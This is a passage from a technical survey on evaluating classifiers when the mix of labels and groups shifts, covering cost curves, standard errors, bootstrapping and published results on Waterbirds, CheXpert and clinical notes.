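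An evaluator can also adjust the threshold at every point on the curve, but the curve then no longer describes one fixed classifier. Godau and colleagues recalibrated each network using the class proportions expected in use, which reduced the average penalty for its errors by 25% compared with no recalibration.

### Cost curves

The cost curves mentioned in the previous section are an older form of the label plot. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) credits them to two papers by Drummond and Holte, from 2000 and 2006. The vertical axis is a normalised loss, which in the form Millard and colleagues give is

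loss = s × (1 − TPR) + (1 − s) × FPR

The horizontal axis, s, combines the share of positives with the costs of the two errors:

s = p × (cost of a miss) / [p × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)]

If both errors cost the same, s equals p and the loss is one minus accuracy. The cost line is then the label curve turned upside down, provided that the label curve keeps P(G|Y) fixed. If 10% of patients are ill and a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, s is 0.69, so the line is as high as it would be with equal costs and 69% of patients ill.

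*Technical Note* (2011) describes a cost plot with one line for each threshold, so changing the threshold means switching lines. In a constructed example with the same 10% and 20-to-1 figures, Baygin and colleagues found a cost of 414 per 1,000 cases at the default threshold of 0.5. The threshold that minimised cost on validation data reduced this to 279.5 on the test data.

The area under a cost curve is the expected cost if every value of s is equally likely. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that, for calibrated scores, AUC is also an average over label proportions, but with weights that depend on the model's own scores. Two models' AUCs may therefore weight the same label proportions differently. AUC also doesn't let an evaluator set the costs of errors separately from the label proportions. A cost curve is more useful when the evaluator knows roughly where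 s will fall.

### Standard errors and effective sample size

Every score on the curve comes from a limited number of test images. Accuracy is a weighted sum of the cell accuracies, and the cells contain different images, so their variances add:

variance = Σ q² × a(1 − a) / n, summed over all cells

Here q is the cell's target proportion, a its accuracy and n its number of test images. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. This calculation assumes the target proportions are known, so the interval is too narrow if a clinic has estimated them from a small sample of patients.

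The effective sample size leaves out the accuracies and depends only on the weights:

effective sample size = 1 / Σ (q² / n)

Suppose, for example, that we weight the 5,794 Waterbirds test images to match the training proportions. Landbirds on land contribute 0.730² / 2,255, or 0.000236, to the sum, and waterbirds on water contribute 0.220² / 642, or 0.000076. The other two cells add less than 0.000001 each. The total is 0.000313, and its reciprocal gives an effective sample size of about 3,200. Most of the reduction comes from landbirds on land, which make up 73% of the mixture but only 39% of the test images.

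A smaller effective sample size doesn't always mean a larger standard error. For the example classifier, the standard error is 0.43 points at the test set's own proportions but only 0.25 points at the training proportions. It is smaller at the training proportions because that mixture consists mostly of images the classifier almost always gets right, and an accuracy near 100% varies little from sample to sample. The effective sample size is best used alongside the standard error, as a warning about the weights.

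The warning matters most when a curve approaches a mixture with a large share of rare examples. The next table uses a test set with the Waterbirds training counts, which include only 56 waterbirds on land, and weights both marginals to 50%.

| Covariance c | −0.25 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.0% | 78.1% | 83.5% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| Effective sample size | 172 | 347 | 652 | 1,482 | 3,247 |
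| Standard error | 3.6 points | 2.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Share of variance from waterbirds on land | 80% | 80% | 79% | 76% | 0% |

The set has 4,795 images, but at the left end it is only about as informative as 172 equally weighted ones. Four-fifths of the variance there comes from the 56 waterbirds on land. Collecting another 56 of them would reduce the standard error from 3.6 to 2.8 points, while adding thousands of landbirds on land would not reduce it.

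Thams and colleagues also warn that large weights make reweighted estimates unreliable. For small shifts, they replace the weights with an approximation around the original mixture, which introduces some error.

The variance formula underestimates uncertainty when a small cell has no mistakes. If the classifier got all 56 waterbirds on land right, a(1 − a) would be zero and the cell would add nothing to the estimated variance. The Wilson interval, which Baygin and colleagues recommend for proportions, runs from 93.6% to 100% in that case. An evaluator can recalculate the curve with the cell's accuracy set to 93.6% to see how much this matters.

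### Testing a slope

All the points on a curve share the same images, so if the 56 waterbirds on land are unusually easy, every point that includes them is too high. An ordinary regression through the points would therefore give a meaningless standard error. When the curve is straight, the points fit the line perfectly, so the standard error would be zero. Random subsamples would add some scatter, but the evaluator could make the standard error as small as they liked by drawing more subsamples of the same images.

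The right test uses the cell accuracies directly. The slope in c is the interaction contrast I, which adds two cell accuracies and subtracts two others, so its variance is

variance of I = Σ a(1 − a) / n, summed over the four cells

On the released Waterbirds test set, the example classifier's I of 0.54 has a standard error of 0.023 and a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.58. For a test set with the training counts, the standard error is 0.072 and the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.68. Both intervals exclude zero, but the steepness of the curve is much less certain in the second case.

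The same method works for other slopes. The evaluator writes the slope as a sum of cell accuracies, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. The slope's variance is then the sum of the cell variances, each multiplied by its squared coefficient. When half the images have water backgrounds, the coefficients for the label slope are +0.5 for each waterbird cell and −0.5 for each landbird cell. On the released test set, this slope is −0.07, with a standard error of 0.011.

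### Bootstrapping and comparing two classifiers

Precision, AUC and calibration error have no equally simple variance formula. For these, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test set:

1. From each cell, draw as many examples as it contains, with replacement.
2. Apply the target weights and recalculate the score at every point on the curve. For AUC, each positive-negative pair counts by the product of its two weights.
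3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. At each point, take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

Drawing within each cell keeps the cell counts fixed, so a rare cell can't come up empty. Using the same draw for the whole curve preserves the correlation between its points, so the evaluator can also get intervals for a slope or for where two curves cross. The bootstrap doesn't help with a small cell that has no mistakes, because every resample of that cell will have none either.

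Each percentile interval applies to only one point on the curve. To build a band that should contain the whole curve 95% of the time, the evaluator can find each resample's largest deviation from the original curve, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations is the number of standard errors the band extends above and below the original curve.

When two classifiers are tested on the same images, their errors usually overlap, because some images are hard for both. The evaluator should therefore compute the difference between their results on each image, which is 1 if only the first is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The variance of the weighted difference is Σ q²v/n, where v is the variance of these differences within a cell.

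For example, the less dependent classifier from the previous section gets 83% of waterbirds on land right, compared with 65% for the example classifier. On 642 images, the 18-point difference has a standard error of 1.5 points if the better classifier is right on every image the other gets right. Treating the two results as independent would give 2.4 points. Checking whether two separate error bars overlap also treats the results as independent, and can miss a real difference.

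To compare two classifiers, Baygin and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for unweighted accuracy and DeLong's method for AUC. McNemar's test uses only the images that exactly one classifier gets right. When the images are weighted, it is simpler to use a bootstrap that resamples images and keeps both classifiers' answers for each image together.

### Patients, training runs and multiple tests

All these formulas assume independent examples, but a classifier's results on several scans of one patient are usually correlated. If each patient has m scans and the correlation between the results of two scans from one patient is ρ, the formulas should use the number of scans divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if five patients have 12 scans each and the correlation is 0.5, the 60 scans give about as much information as nine independent scans.

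Baygin and colleagues built an example with 700 recordings from 10 participants. When each participant's result was the majority answer over their recordings, accuracy was 70%, with a 95% interval from 34.8% to 93.3%. Treating the 700 recordings as independent would give an interval of only about 67% to 73% for the same accuracy. Resampling whole participants in the bootstrap avoids this false precision. If one participant's recordings fall into several cells, the bootstrap has to resample participants from the whole test set and recompute the cell counts and weights each time.

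**Training runs.** Error bars from the test set apply to one trained classifier. A claim about a training method must also account for randomness in training, such as the order in which the network sees the images. Yang and colleagues trained standard classifiers on Waterbirds with three random seeds. The lowest cell accuracy averaged 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. At that accuracy, the standard error from sampling a cell of 642 images would be only about 1.8 points.

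With three runs, the 95% interval for the method's average based on those figures is wide, from about 57% to 81%. More seeds would narrow it but would not remove the error from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same ones. Plotting one thin line per run helps readers see whether the slope is consistent.

If none of 20 classifiers has a real slope, testing each at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average. Correcting for every point on every curve would be too strict, because the points share the same data. It is better to choose a few slopes in advance and correct only for those. Holm's method, for example, applies the strictest limit to the smallest p-value and gradually looser limits to the rest.

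Picking the worst cell after seeing the results also biases its measured accuracy downward. If eight cells of 50 images each all have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 72% on average. A new sample from that cell would probably show a higher accuracy, even though the classifier had not improved.

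## Results of published tests

Researchers have run tests of this kind on tweets, clinical notes, pictures of birds, chest X-rays and heart recordings. The experiments in this section date from 2016 to 2024, and their classifiers are small by 2026 standards. Most are logistic regressions or image networks such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Their scores don't show how a current language model or vision-language model would do. Kim and colleagues published an experiment with TabPFN in 2026, but it varied the training mixture and kept the four test groups equal in size.

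### Tweets and clinical notes

Landeiro and Culotta compared ordinary logistic regression with **back-door adjustment**, a method borrowed from causal inference. During training, the classifier receives the group as an extra input. To classify a new text, it calculates the probability of the label once for each possible group and averages the results, so it doesn't need to know the text's actual group:

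P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z) × P(z), summed over the groups z

Here P(z) is the share of group z in the training data. When the label is a Twitter user's city and the group is gender, the extra input accounts for the link between the two. The classifier then puts less weight on words that men and women use at different rates.

In their 2016 paper, the adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81% in one of a wide range of training and test relationships, so this isn't a typical gain. Their 2017 test used data from 6,000 users, split evenly among the four combinations of gender and city before sampling. When gender and city were less correlated in the test set than in training, the adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.79 to 0.85.

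The adjustment needs accurate genders in the training data. Landeiro and Culotta measured robustness by the standard deviation of F1 across the different shifts, so a smaller value means a flatter curve. The standard deviation rose from 0.028 to 0.062 when they deliberately mislabeled 20% of the genders. With genders predicted by another classifier, it was 0.064, and the adjusted model did little better than ordinary logistic regression. Their correction, which changes predicted genders until their correlation with the label looks right, reduced it to 0.021 and raised F1 by 10 to 15 points at the most extreme shifts. But when the gender predictor was poor, with an F1 of 0.557, the correction increased it from 0.072 to 0.124.

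The second task was to predict whether a Twitter user smokes. When the training and test correlations were equal, the adjusted models, though more robust, scored about five points lower than the ordinary one.

Their plots show only the gap between the training and test correlations. A classifier trained at 0.8 and tested at 0.4 has the same gap as one trained at 0.4 and tested at 0, so the slope isn't the interaction contrast of any one classifier.

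Ding and colleagues applied the same adjustment to the clinical notes from Washington and MIMIC. They repeated each of their 1,287 settings five times and scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all thresholds. This score depends on the share of positive notes, which was constant within each curve of results but differed between curves. The share was 41% when MIMIC supplied 30% of the notes and 32% when MIMIC supplied 60%. Scores are therefore directly comparable only within the same curve of results.

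The models received each note either as a list of its words or as 384 numbers from Sentence-BERT, a small language model. With word lists, the adjusted models scored between 0.90 and 0.94 and the unadjusted ones between 0.87 and 0.95. Sentence-BERT gave the best scores near the training mixture, but its scores changed more sharply as the test mixture changed, with or without the adjustment.

The better model depended on the direction of the shift. In training, α was 0.4, so the share of positive notes was two and a half times as high in Washington as in MIMIC. As α rose and more of the positive notes came from MIMIC, the adjusted models eventually scored higher than the plain models, by 0.02 to 0.04 with word lists and by 0.04 to 0.06 with Sentence-BERT. When α fell below 0.4, the plain models scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher.

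This one-sided advantage is expected from any method that removes a shortcut, though Ding and colleagues say it raises questions about where the method applies. A plain model can treat the style of a Washington note as evidence of drug abuse, and this evidence becomes more reliable as α falls. The two curves cross for the same reason as those of the two bird classifiers earlier. The adjusted models also look better than they might on a balanced grid, because only eight of the 201 tested values of α between 0 and 10 are below the training value.

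### Training a network to ignore the shortcut

Makar and colleagues made bird pictures by pasting gulls and warblers onto water and land backgrounds. In one training set, bird and background were independent. In another, 90% of the water pictures showed gulls and 90% of the land pictures showed warblers. They varied this percentage across a series of test sets and averaged the AUC over 20 simulations. Their definition of the shift keeps the proportion of each label fixed. If half the birds are gulls throughout, using the same percentage for both backgrounds means that half the backgrounds must be water, so the proportion of each background stays fixed too.

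Networks trained on independent data had roughly the same AUC across test mixtures, whichever training method they used. After training on correlated data, ordinary networks lost AUC as the test mixture moved away from the training mixture. Makar and colleagues' method lost the least. It weights the training images so that bird and background become independent, and penalizes differences in the network's internal features between water and land pictures.

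They also trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the group. In training, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. In the shifted test set, half of each group had it. The table gives the average AUC over five simulations.

| Training method | Training mixture | Shifted mixture | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
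| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Penalty within each label | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

Applying the penalty within each label gave the smallest drop in AUC on the shifted mixture, 0.02. The combination of weights and penalty dropped by 0.10 but still had the higher AUC there. Its lead of 0.04 is only about 1.6 standard errors, so five simulations are too few to show which method is better.

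This test changed the prevalence of pneumonia as well as its dependence on sex. In the training set, 30% of patients had pneumonia, which at those rates means that a quarter of all patients were women. In the shifted set, half of each sex had pneumonia, so half of all patients did. The rise from 30% to 50% does not by itself affect AUC, but it would have affected accuracy or precision.

### Falling, flat and U-shaped curves

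Sun and colleagues compared ignoring a shortcut with adapting to it. Their first dataset, Colored MNIST, contains handwritten digits in red or green. The label is whether the digit is below five, and the group is the colour. Their second, CheXpert, contains 224,316 chest X-rays, with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as the label and sex as the group. They trained on a mixture with a strong dependence between label and group (λ = 0.05) and measured AUC on 21 test mixtures, from total correlation to total anticorrelation.

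On both datasets the curves had three shapes:

- Ordinary classifiers declined steadily as the test mixture moved away from the training mixture.
- Classifiers trained to ignore the group stayed roughly flat.
- Classifiers that adapted to the proportions in each test set traced a U. They were about as good as the flat ones when label and group were independent, and better everywhere else.

An example produces all three. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and half the backgrounds are water. A classifier can always identify the background, but it identifies the bird correctly only 80% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1. In training, 95% of birds are on their matching background, so the background alone gives odds of 19 to 1. Whenever the two disagree, the background is the better predictor, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on it. The table shows accuracy as the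 share of matching backgrounds changes.

| Birds on their matching background | 95% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Ignores the background | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Adapts to the current share | 95% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

At 5%, the adapting classifier treats water as a sign of a landbird, which is right 95% of the time. The background is useless only when it is independent of the label. The bottom of this U is flat because the evidence from the bird is either right or wrong. Real images give evidence of varying strength, so even a background weakly related to the label can decide how an unclear bird is classified. This makes the U smooth, and Sun and colleagues found that it touched the flat line only when background and label were independent.

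The paper compares this with medical diagnosis. A positive test is weaker evidence of a disease when the disease is rare among patients with a similar background, and a doctor who ignored that would make more mistakes. Similarly, if an X-ray reveals a patient's sex and the disease is more common in one sex, sex is useful evidence as long as the classifier uses the current disease rates for each sex. In CheXpert, a simple model predicted sex from the X-ray features with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.861 for effusion.

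To adapt, a classifier needs to estimate the current proportions without labels. Sun and colleagues train it to predict the cell instead of the label, then run the two steps of SLD on the four cells. The result was closer to that of a model given the true proportions when each batch had 512 unlabelled images than when it had 64. When they skipped calibration on CheXpert, there was a large gap between the curves for the estimated and true proportions. The method assumes that all the images in a batch come from the same mixture, so it could go wrong if a hospital pooled scans from two very different clinics.

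Adapting can improve a classifier's overall performance but lower its accuracy on the rare cells. In the example above, when 95% of birds are on their matching background, the adapting classifier gets every bird on the other background wrong, so its lowest cell accuracy is 0%, compared with 80% for the classifier that ignores the background. On CelebA, adapting reduced Sun and colleagues' lowest cell accuracy from 85% to 51%. On CivilComments, the adapted classifier did worse even on average, at 85.0% compared with 88.0% for an ordinary one. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that in some uses it is wrong or forbidden to base a decision on a patient's sex, even if doing so improves the score.

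Sun and colleagues describe their anchors as totally correlated and totally anticorrelated, with no dependence halfway between them. This doesn't prove that both marginals stayed at 50%, because the earlier example in which the share of men rises from 20% to 80% also fits that description.

A fixed classifier has the same AUC curve whether or not the overall share of men changes, because in both cases the share of men falls from 100% to 0% among the sick and rises from 0% to 100% among the healthy, at the same rate. Its accuracy curve could differ between the two cases. If the share of sick patients also changed between the anchors, the AUC curve could differ as well.

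### Balancing race, age and prevalence

A patient's sex or race can be read from an X-ray, but a disease classifier may not use that information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) investigated whether classifiers use it, partly by resampling test sets, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Earlier studies had found that X-ray classifiers made different kinds of error for different racial groups, but those studies used test sets with the same imbalances as the training sets.

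Glocker and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, a second large collection. They set a single decision threshold for all patients to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. They then drew a new test set from each collection, with replacement, so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and disease rates. The table shows the rates for Black patients minus those for White patients, in percentage points.

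| Task and collection | TPR gap, original | TPR gap, resampled | FPR gap, original | FPR gap, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", CheXpert | +5 | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR | +5 | +3 | +6 | +1 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | −6 | −6 | −5 | −3 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | −5 | −5 | −7 | −6 |

A false positive for "no finding" occurs when the network classifies a sick patient's scan as healthy. This error was more common for Black patients in the original test sets. After resampling, the difference disappeared in CheXpert and nearly disappeared in MIMIC-CXR. For pleural effusion, the gap in false positives shrank a little, but the gap in true positives didn't shrink.

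Equalising the disease rates can't explain these changes directly, because TPR and FPR are each calculated within one label. Age is a more likely explanation. Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and the network tended towards "no finding" for younger patients. Such a network would call more scans from a younger group healthy, both correctly and incorrectly. A change in the overall threshold is a poor explanation on its own, because it would move every group's rates in the same direction, whereas in MIMIC-CXR the FPR for "no finding" fell from 25% to 21% for Black patients but rose from 19% to 20% for White patients.

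The gaps for pleural effusion have different explanations in the two datasets. In MIMIC-CXR, TPR minus FPR was about the same for Black and White patients, at 64 and 63 points. The network separated sick from healthy patients about equally well in both groups, but the shared threshold was in effect stricter for Black patients. In CheXpert, the figures were 54 and 57 points, and AUC was also slightly lower for Black patients, so the network did somewhat worse on them. Glocker and colleagues didn't find strong evidence that the networks used race. They note that wrong diagnoses in the data, which resampling can't correct, could also cause such gaps.

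The resampled results look more precise than they are. CheXpert's test set contains only 312 "no finding" scans from Black patients. The 95% interval for the true positive rate on these scans ran from 80% to 88% in the original set but only from 80% to 82% after resampling. Drawing the same scans repeatedly can't add information, so the true interval must be several times wider. The fall in the gap in true positive rates from five points to one is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

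Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other collection, and the gaps stayed much the same. They take this as a sign that the make-up of the test sets caused the gaps. That is plausible, although two American collections could also share a bias.

### A growing share of older patients

Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, changed the distribution of one attribute, age. They used PTB-XL, a set of 21,837 electrocardiograms from 18,885 patients, and a network that detects four kinds of heart abnormality. They sampled from the test set to raise the share of patients over 74 from 25% to 90%. This was a demographic shift, because they kept the rate of each abnormality the same within each age group. The abnormalities became more common overall because they are more common in older patients.

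Accuracy fell for all four abnormalities on test sets with older patients, and AUC fell for all but conduction disturbance, a fault in how electrical signals travel through the heart. These declines don't show that the network relied on age. The accuracy of a program that always answered "no abnormality" would also have fallen, from 88% to 84% for hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) and from under 80% to under 70% for the others. Recordings from older patients may also be harder to interpret. Training a separate network on each mixture would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Blaas and colleagues had only about 3,500 suitable training recordings.

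Giving the network the patient's age brought small gains for some abnormalities but no consistent improvement, averaged over 100 training runs. The network couldn't simply have inferred the patient's age from the recording already, because a model trained to do that explained only 64% of the variation in age.

In a simulation by Blaas and colleagues, giving the classifier each patient's group produced a much larger gain. The disease raised a biomarker in one group and lowered it in the other. A classifier that received only the biomarker, trained on data in which the second group made up 40% of patients, did worse than chance once that group exceeded 80%. A classifier that also received the group matched the best possible result whatever the second group's share.

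This worked because the disease rate within each group never changed, so the correct probability for a given biomarker and group stayed the same. In another simulation, they changed the association between disease and group instead. The classifier that received the group was no longer reliable, and could do worse than the one that ignored the group. A developer who expects the mix of patients to change should therefore consider adding the group as an input. If disease rates within groups may change, it is safer to ignore the group, or to adapt to the new rates as Sun and colleagues do.

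### Comparing the designs

The experiments move different quantities, so a falling curve has a different explanation in each.

| Experiment | What moves | What a change in score could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Landeiro and Culotta | Dependence, in both training and test data | Reliance on gender, averaged over many classifiers |
| Ding and colleagues | Dependence | Reliance on the source of a note |
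| Makar and colleagues, birds | Dependence | Reliance on the background |
| Makar and colleagues, X-rays | Dependence and disease rate | Reliance on sex, when scored by AUC |
| Sun and colleagues | Dependence, possibly a marginal too | Reliance on colour or sex |
| Glocker and colleagues | Race, age and disease rates together | Mainly differences in age |
| Blaas and colleagues | Age mix, and disease rates with it | Harder recordings, more disease or reliance on age |

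Even among tests that change only the dependence between label and group, the effect sizes aren't comparable, because the tests use different scores and the shortcut wasn't equally strong in training. When half of Ding and colleagues' clinical notes came from each source, the training correlation between label and source was −0.31. The corresponding correlation was 0.8 in Makar and colleagues' bird pictures, and 0.9 in Sun and colleagues' training mixture if labels and groups were each split evenly. The losses on the clinical notes may be small only because the models gained little in training by using the shortcut.

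Cell accuracies are easier to compare, because a reader can use them to calculate the curve for any mixture. Sun and colleagues list them for Waterbirds, averaged over four training runs. With ordinary training, they were 99.0% for landbirds on land, 86.6% for landbirds on water, 86.0% for waterbirds on land and 95.8% for waterbirds on water, which gives an interaction contrast of 0.22. When they trained a network as if all four cells were equally common, the accuracies were 94.4%, 88.4%, 91.3% and 93.2%, in the same order, and the contrast was 0.08.

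With both marginals at 50%, the ordinary network's accuracy would rise from 86.3% when no birds are on matching backgrounds to 97.4% when all of them are. The other network's accuracy would rise only from 89.9% to 93.8%. The two networks would be almost exactly equal, at 91.8%, when bird type and background are independent. The ordinary network is therefore the better choice when more than half the birds are on matching backgrounds, and the other network is better when fewer than half are.

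## How the test relates to subpopulation shift benchmarks

Researchers who compare training methods usually want a single score for each method, which an accuracy curve doesn't provide. They often use benchmarks for **subpopulation shift**, a change in cell proportions between the training data and the data a classifier is later used on. Each benchmark has a training set with one mixture of cells and a labelled test set for scoring the classifier on another mixture. Waterbirds and CelebA are two of the most common. The usual score is the lowest cell accuracy, known in these benchmarks as **worst-group accuracy**.

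### The worst of all mixtures

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the cell accuracies, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. It equals the lowest when every test example comes from that cell. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest accuracy the classifier could have on any joint table:

min over all tables q of Σ q(y,g) × a(y,g) = min a(y,g)

For the example classifier from the earlier sections, this is 65%, its accuracy on a test set containing only waterbirds on land.

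Sagawa and colleagues train their networks for this worst mixture. They consider only mixtures of known cells because many distributions near the training data are implausible, and preparing a classifier for all of them can make it too pessimistic. But some mixtures of known cells are also implausible, such as a collection made up entirely of waterbirds on land.

If an evaluator can rule out some mixtures, the worst-case accuracy is higher. When both marginals are fixed, the dependence curve is a straight line, so the lowest accuracy is at one end of the permitted range. If the interaction contrast I is positive, that end has the fewest possible birds on their matching background. With the marginals of the released Waterbirds test set, that mixture has 22.2% waterbirds on land, 50% landbirds on water and 27.8% landbirds on land.

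| What the evaluator holds fixed | Worst mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only waterbirds on land | 65.0% |
| 50% water backgrounds | Half waterbirds on land, half landbirds on water | 70.0% |
| 22.2% waterbirds | All waterbirds on land, all landbirds on water | 72.8% |
| Both marginals | No waterbirds on water | 79.5% |
| Both marginals, and c not below 0 | Label and background independent | 85.4% |

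When the proportions of labels and groups are both fixed, the lowest possible accuracy equals the worst-group accuracy only if the classifier does as badly on every label-group combination in the test set as it does on the worst one. Usually those proportions require the test set to include some easier examples.

CivilComments doesn't fit this scheme exactly. Its labels are toxic and non-toxic, and its attributes are eight identities that a comment may mention. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* that the 16 resulting groups overlap. For example, a comment that mentions both women and a religion belongs to two of them. If a classifier is especially bad at such comments, its accuracy on a collection with many of them could fall below the worst-group score.

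### Four types of shift

Yang and colleagues sort subpopulation shifts into four types. They start from Bayes' theorem, and treat each input as a combination of core features, such as the bird, and attributes, such as the background:

P(y|x) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] × [P(attribute|y, core) / P(attribute|core)] × P(y)

They assume that the first factor, the evidence from the bird itself, stays the same. The second factor changes when the background becomes a better or worse clue to the label, and the third changes when a label becomes more or less common. The table matches their types of shift to the quantities in the test.

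| Type | In the training data | In the test data | Matching quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | One label is much more common than another | Labels are equally common | Label marginal p |
| Attribute imbalance | Within a label, one group is much more common than another | Groups are equally common | Group marginal r |
| Spurious correlation | A group is much more common with one label than overall | It is equally common with every label | Dependence c |
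| Attribute generalization | A group never occurs | It occurs | Empty cells in the training table |

The match is loose for attribute imbalance, because its definition compares groups within a label. Suppose half of all birds are waterbirds, half of all backgrounds are water, and 95% of each kind of bird is on its matching background. Within each label, one background is then 19 times as common as the other, which meets the condition for attribute imbalance in training. But the group marginal is already balanced, so balancing the test set would only require changing the dependence between label and group.

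A dataset can have class imbalance even if its label proportions barely change between training and test. Yang and colleagues mark Waterbirds as having class imbalance, attribute imbalance and spurious correlation, but the share of waterbirds falls only from 23.2% in the training set to 22.2% in the test set. They measure label balance by normalised entropy, which is 1 when all labels are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. It is 0.78 for the training set and 0.76 for the test set, so the test set is slightly less balanced.

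Spurious correlation is measured by normalised mutual information, which shows how much information the background gives about the label on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls from 0.67 in the Waterbirds training set to 0 in the test set.

For attribute generalization, the cells are empty in the training data, but an evaluator can still measure accuracy in them if the test set includes examples from them. NICO++, an image collection with 60 labels and six attributes, has 360 possible cells, at least one of which is empty in training. Yang and colleagues also place ImageNetBG and Living17 in this category, but these datasets have no recorded attribute, so an evaluator can't build a joint table for them.

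### Which shifts the training methods help with

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, texts, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, picked the best on validation data and repeated the training with three random seeds. They trained over 10,000 models. Their main results are for the case where groups are not recorded in the training or validation data, so methods designed to balance the combinations of label and group could balance only the labels.

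The methods consistently raised worst-group accuracy on datasets dominated by spurious correlation or class imbalance, but barely raised it on datasets dominated by attribute imbalance. The table compares standard training with the best of the 16 other methods in the main results.

| Dataset | Types of shift marked | Standard training | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 89.0% |
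| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 74.1% |
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| Living17 | Attribute generalization | 27.7% | 33.1% |

Picking the best of 16 methods inflates the results in the last column, so the tiny gains on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR are even stronger evidence that the methods help little on those datasets. Yang and colleagues report that the methods did even worse on attribute generalization, although several gained a few points on Living17.

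They also rebalanced the two parts of a network separately. Rebalancing only the final layer, which turns the network's features into a label, raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlation and 11.9 for class imbalance, but did nothing for attribute imbalance. Rebalancing the training of the features gained 1.1 points for attribute imbalance and nothing for the other types. Part of the gain from the final layer may come from a better decision threshold, as in the results of Seo and Han. Unlike a worst-group score, the label slope and the interaction contrast would help to show whether it does.

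The choice of validation score also affected worst-group accuracy. On six datasets, using overall accuracy to choose when to stop training lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points compared with the best possible choice. Using accuracy on the worst label lowered it by only 1.8 points and did not require recorded groups.

Worst-label accuracy is the lowest accuracy possible when the label proportions change but each label keeps its mix of groups. It can rank versions of a network well and still be a poor guide to accuracy on the worst cell. At the Waterbirds training proportions, the example classifier gets 93.5% of waterbirds and 97.8% of landbirds right, but only 65% of waterbirds on land.

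### Splitting the loss on Waterbirds

For one classifier, the accuracy formula shows how much each change in the mixture matters. Between the Waterbirds training and test proportions, waterbirds go from 23.2% to 22.2%, water backgrounds from 25.9% to 50%, and c from 0.160 to 0. The example classifier's accuracy falls from 96.8% to 85.4%. Changing one quantity at a time splits the loss as follows:

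1. Removing the dependence lowers accuracy by 0.160 × 0.54, or 8.7 points.
2. Lowering the share of waterbirds raises accuracy by 0.2 points.
3. Raising the share of water backgrounds lowers accuracy by 2.9 points.

About three-quarters of the loss therefore comes from the dependence, but this share varies with the order of the steps and the measure of dependence.

| Order of changes | Kept constant until the dependence changes | Dependence | Backgrounds | Labels |
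|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence, labels, backgrounds | Not needed | −8.7 | −2.9 | +0.2 |
| Dependence, backgrounds, labels | Not needed | −8.7 | −2.8 | +0.1 |
| Labels, backgrounds, dependence | Odds ratio | −5.9 | −5.3 | −0.1 |
| Labels, backgrounds, dependence | Covariance | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Removing the dependence first gives the same result whether the evaluator measures dependence by the odds ratio or the covariance. If the evaluator changes the backgrounds first and holds the odds ratio constant, the covariance falls from 0.155 to 0.110, and the loss from this fall is attributed to the change in backgrounds. Holding the covariance constant in the same order would require waterbirds on land to make up −5.0% of the images, which is impossible.

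How Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset suggests another way to divide the loss. They lowered the share of each kind of bird on its matching background from 95% to 50%, which changed both the group marginal and the dependence between label and group. If these are counted as one change, that change accounts for the whole loss, and the change in label proportions adds back 0.1 points. Anyone who publishes such a breakdown should therefore state the order of the changes and the measure used.

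The ordinary Waterbirds network of Sun and colleagues shows a similar pattern with real cell accuracies. Its accuracy would fall from 97.7% at the training proportions to 92.4% at the test proportions. In the first order in the table, the change in dependence between labels and backgrounds lowers accuracy by 3.6 points, the change in background proportions lowers it by 1.8, and the change in label proportions raises it by 0.1.

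### Which average a paper reports

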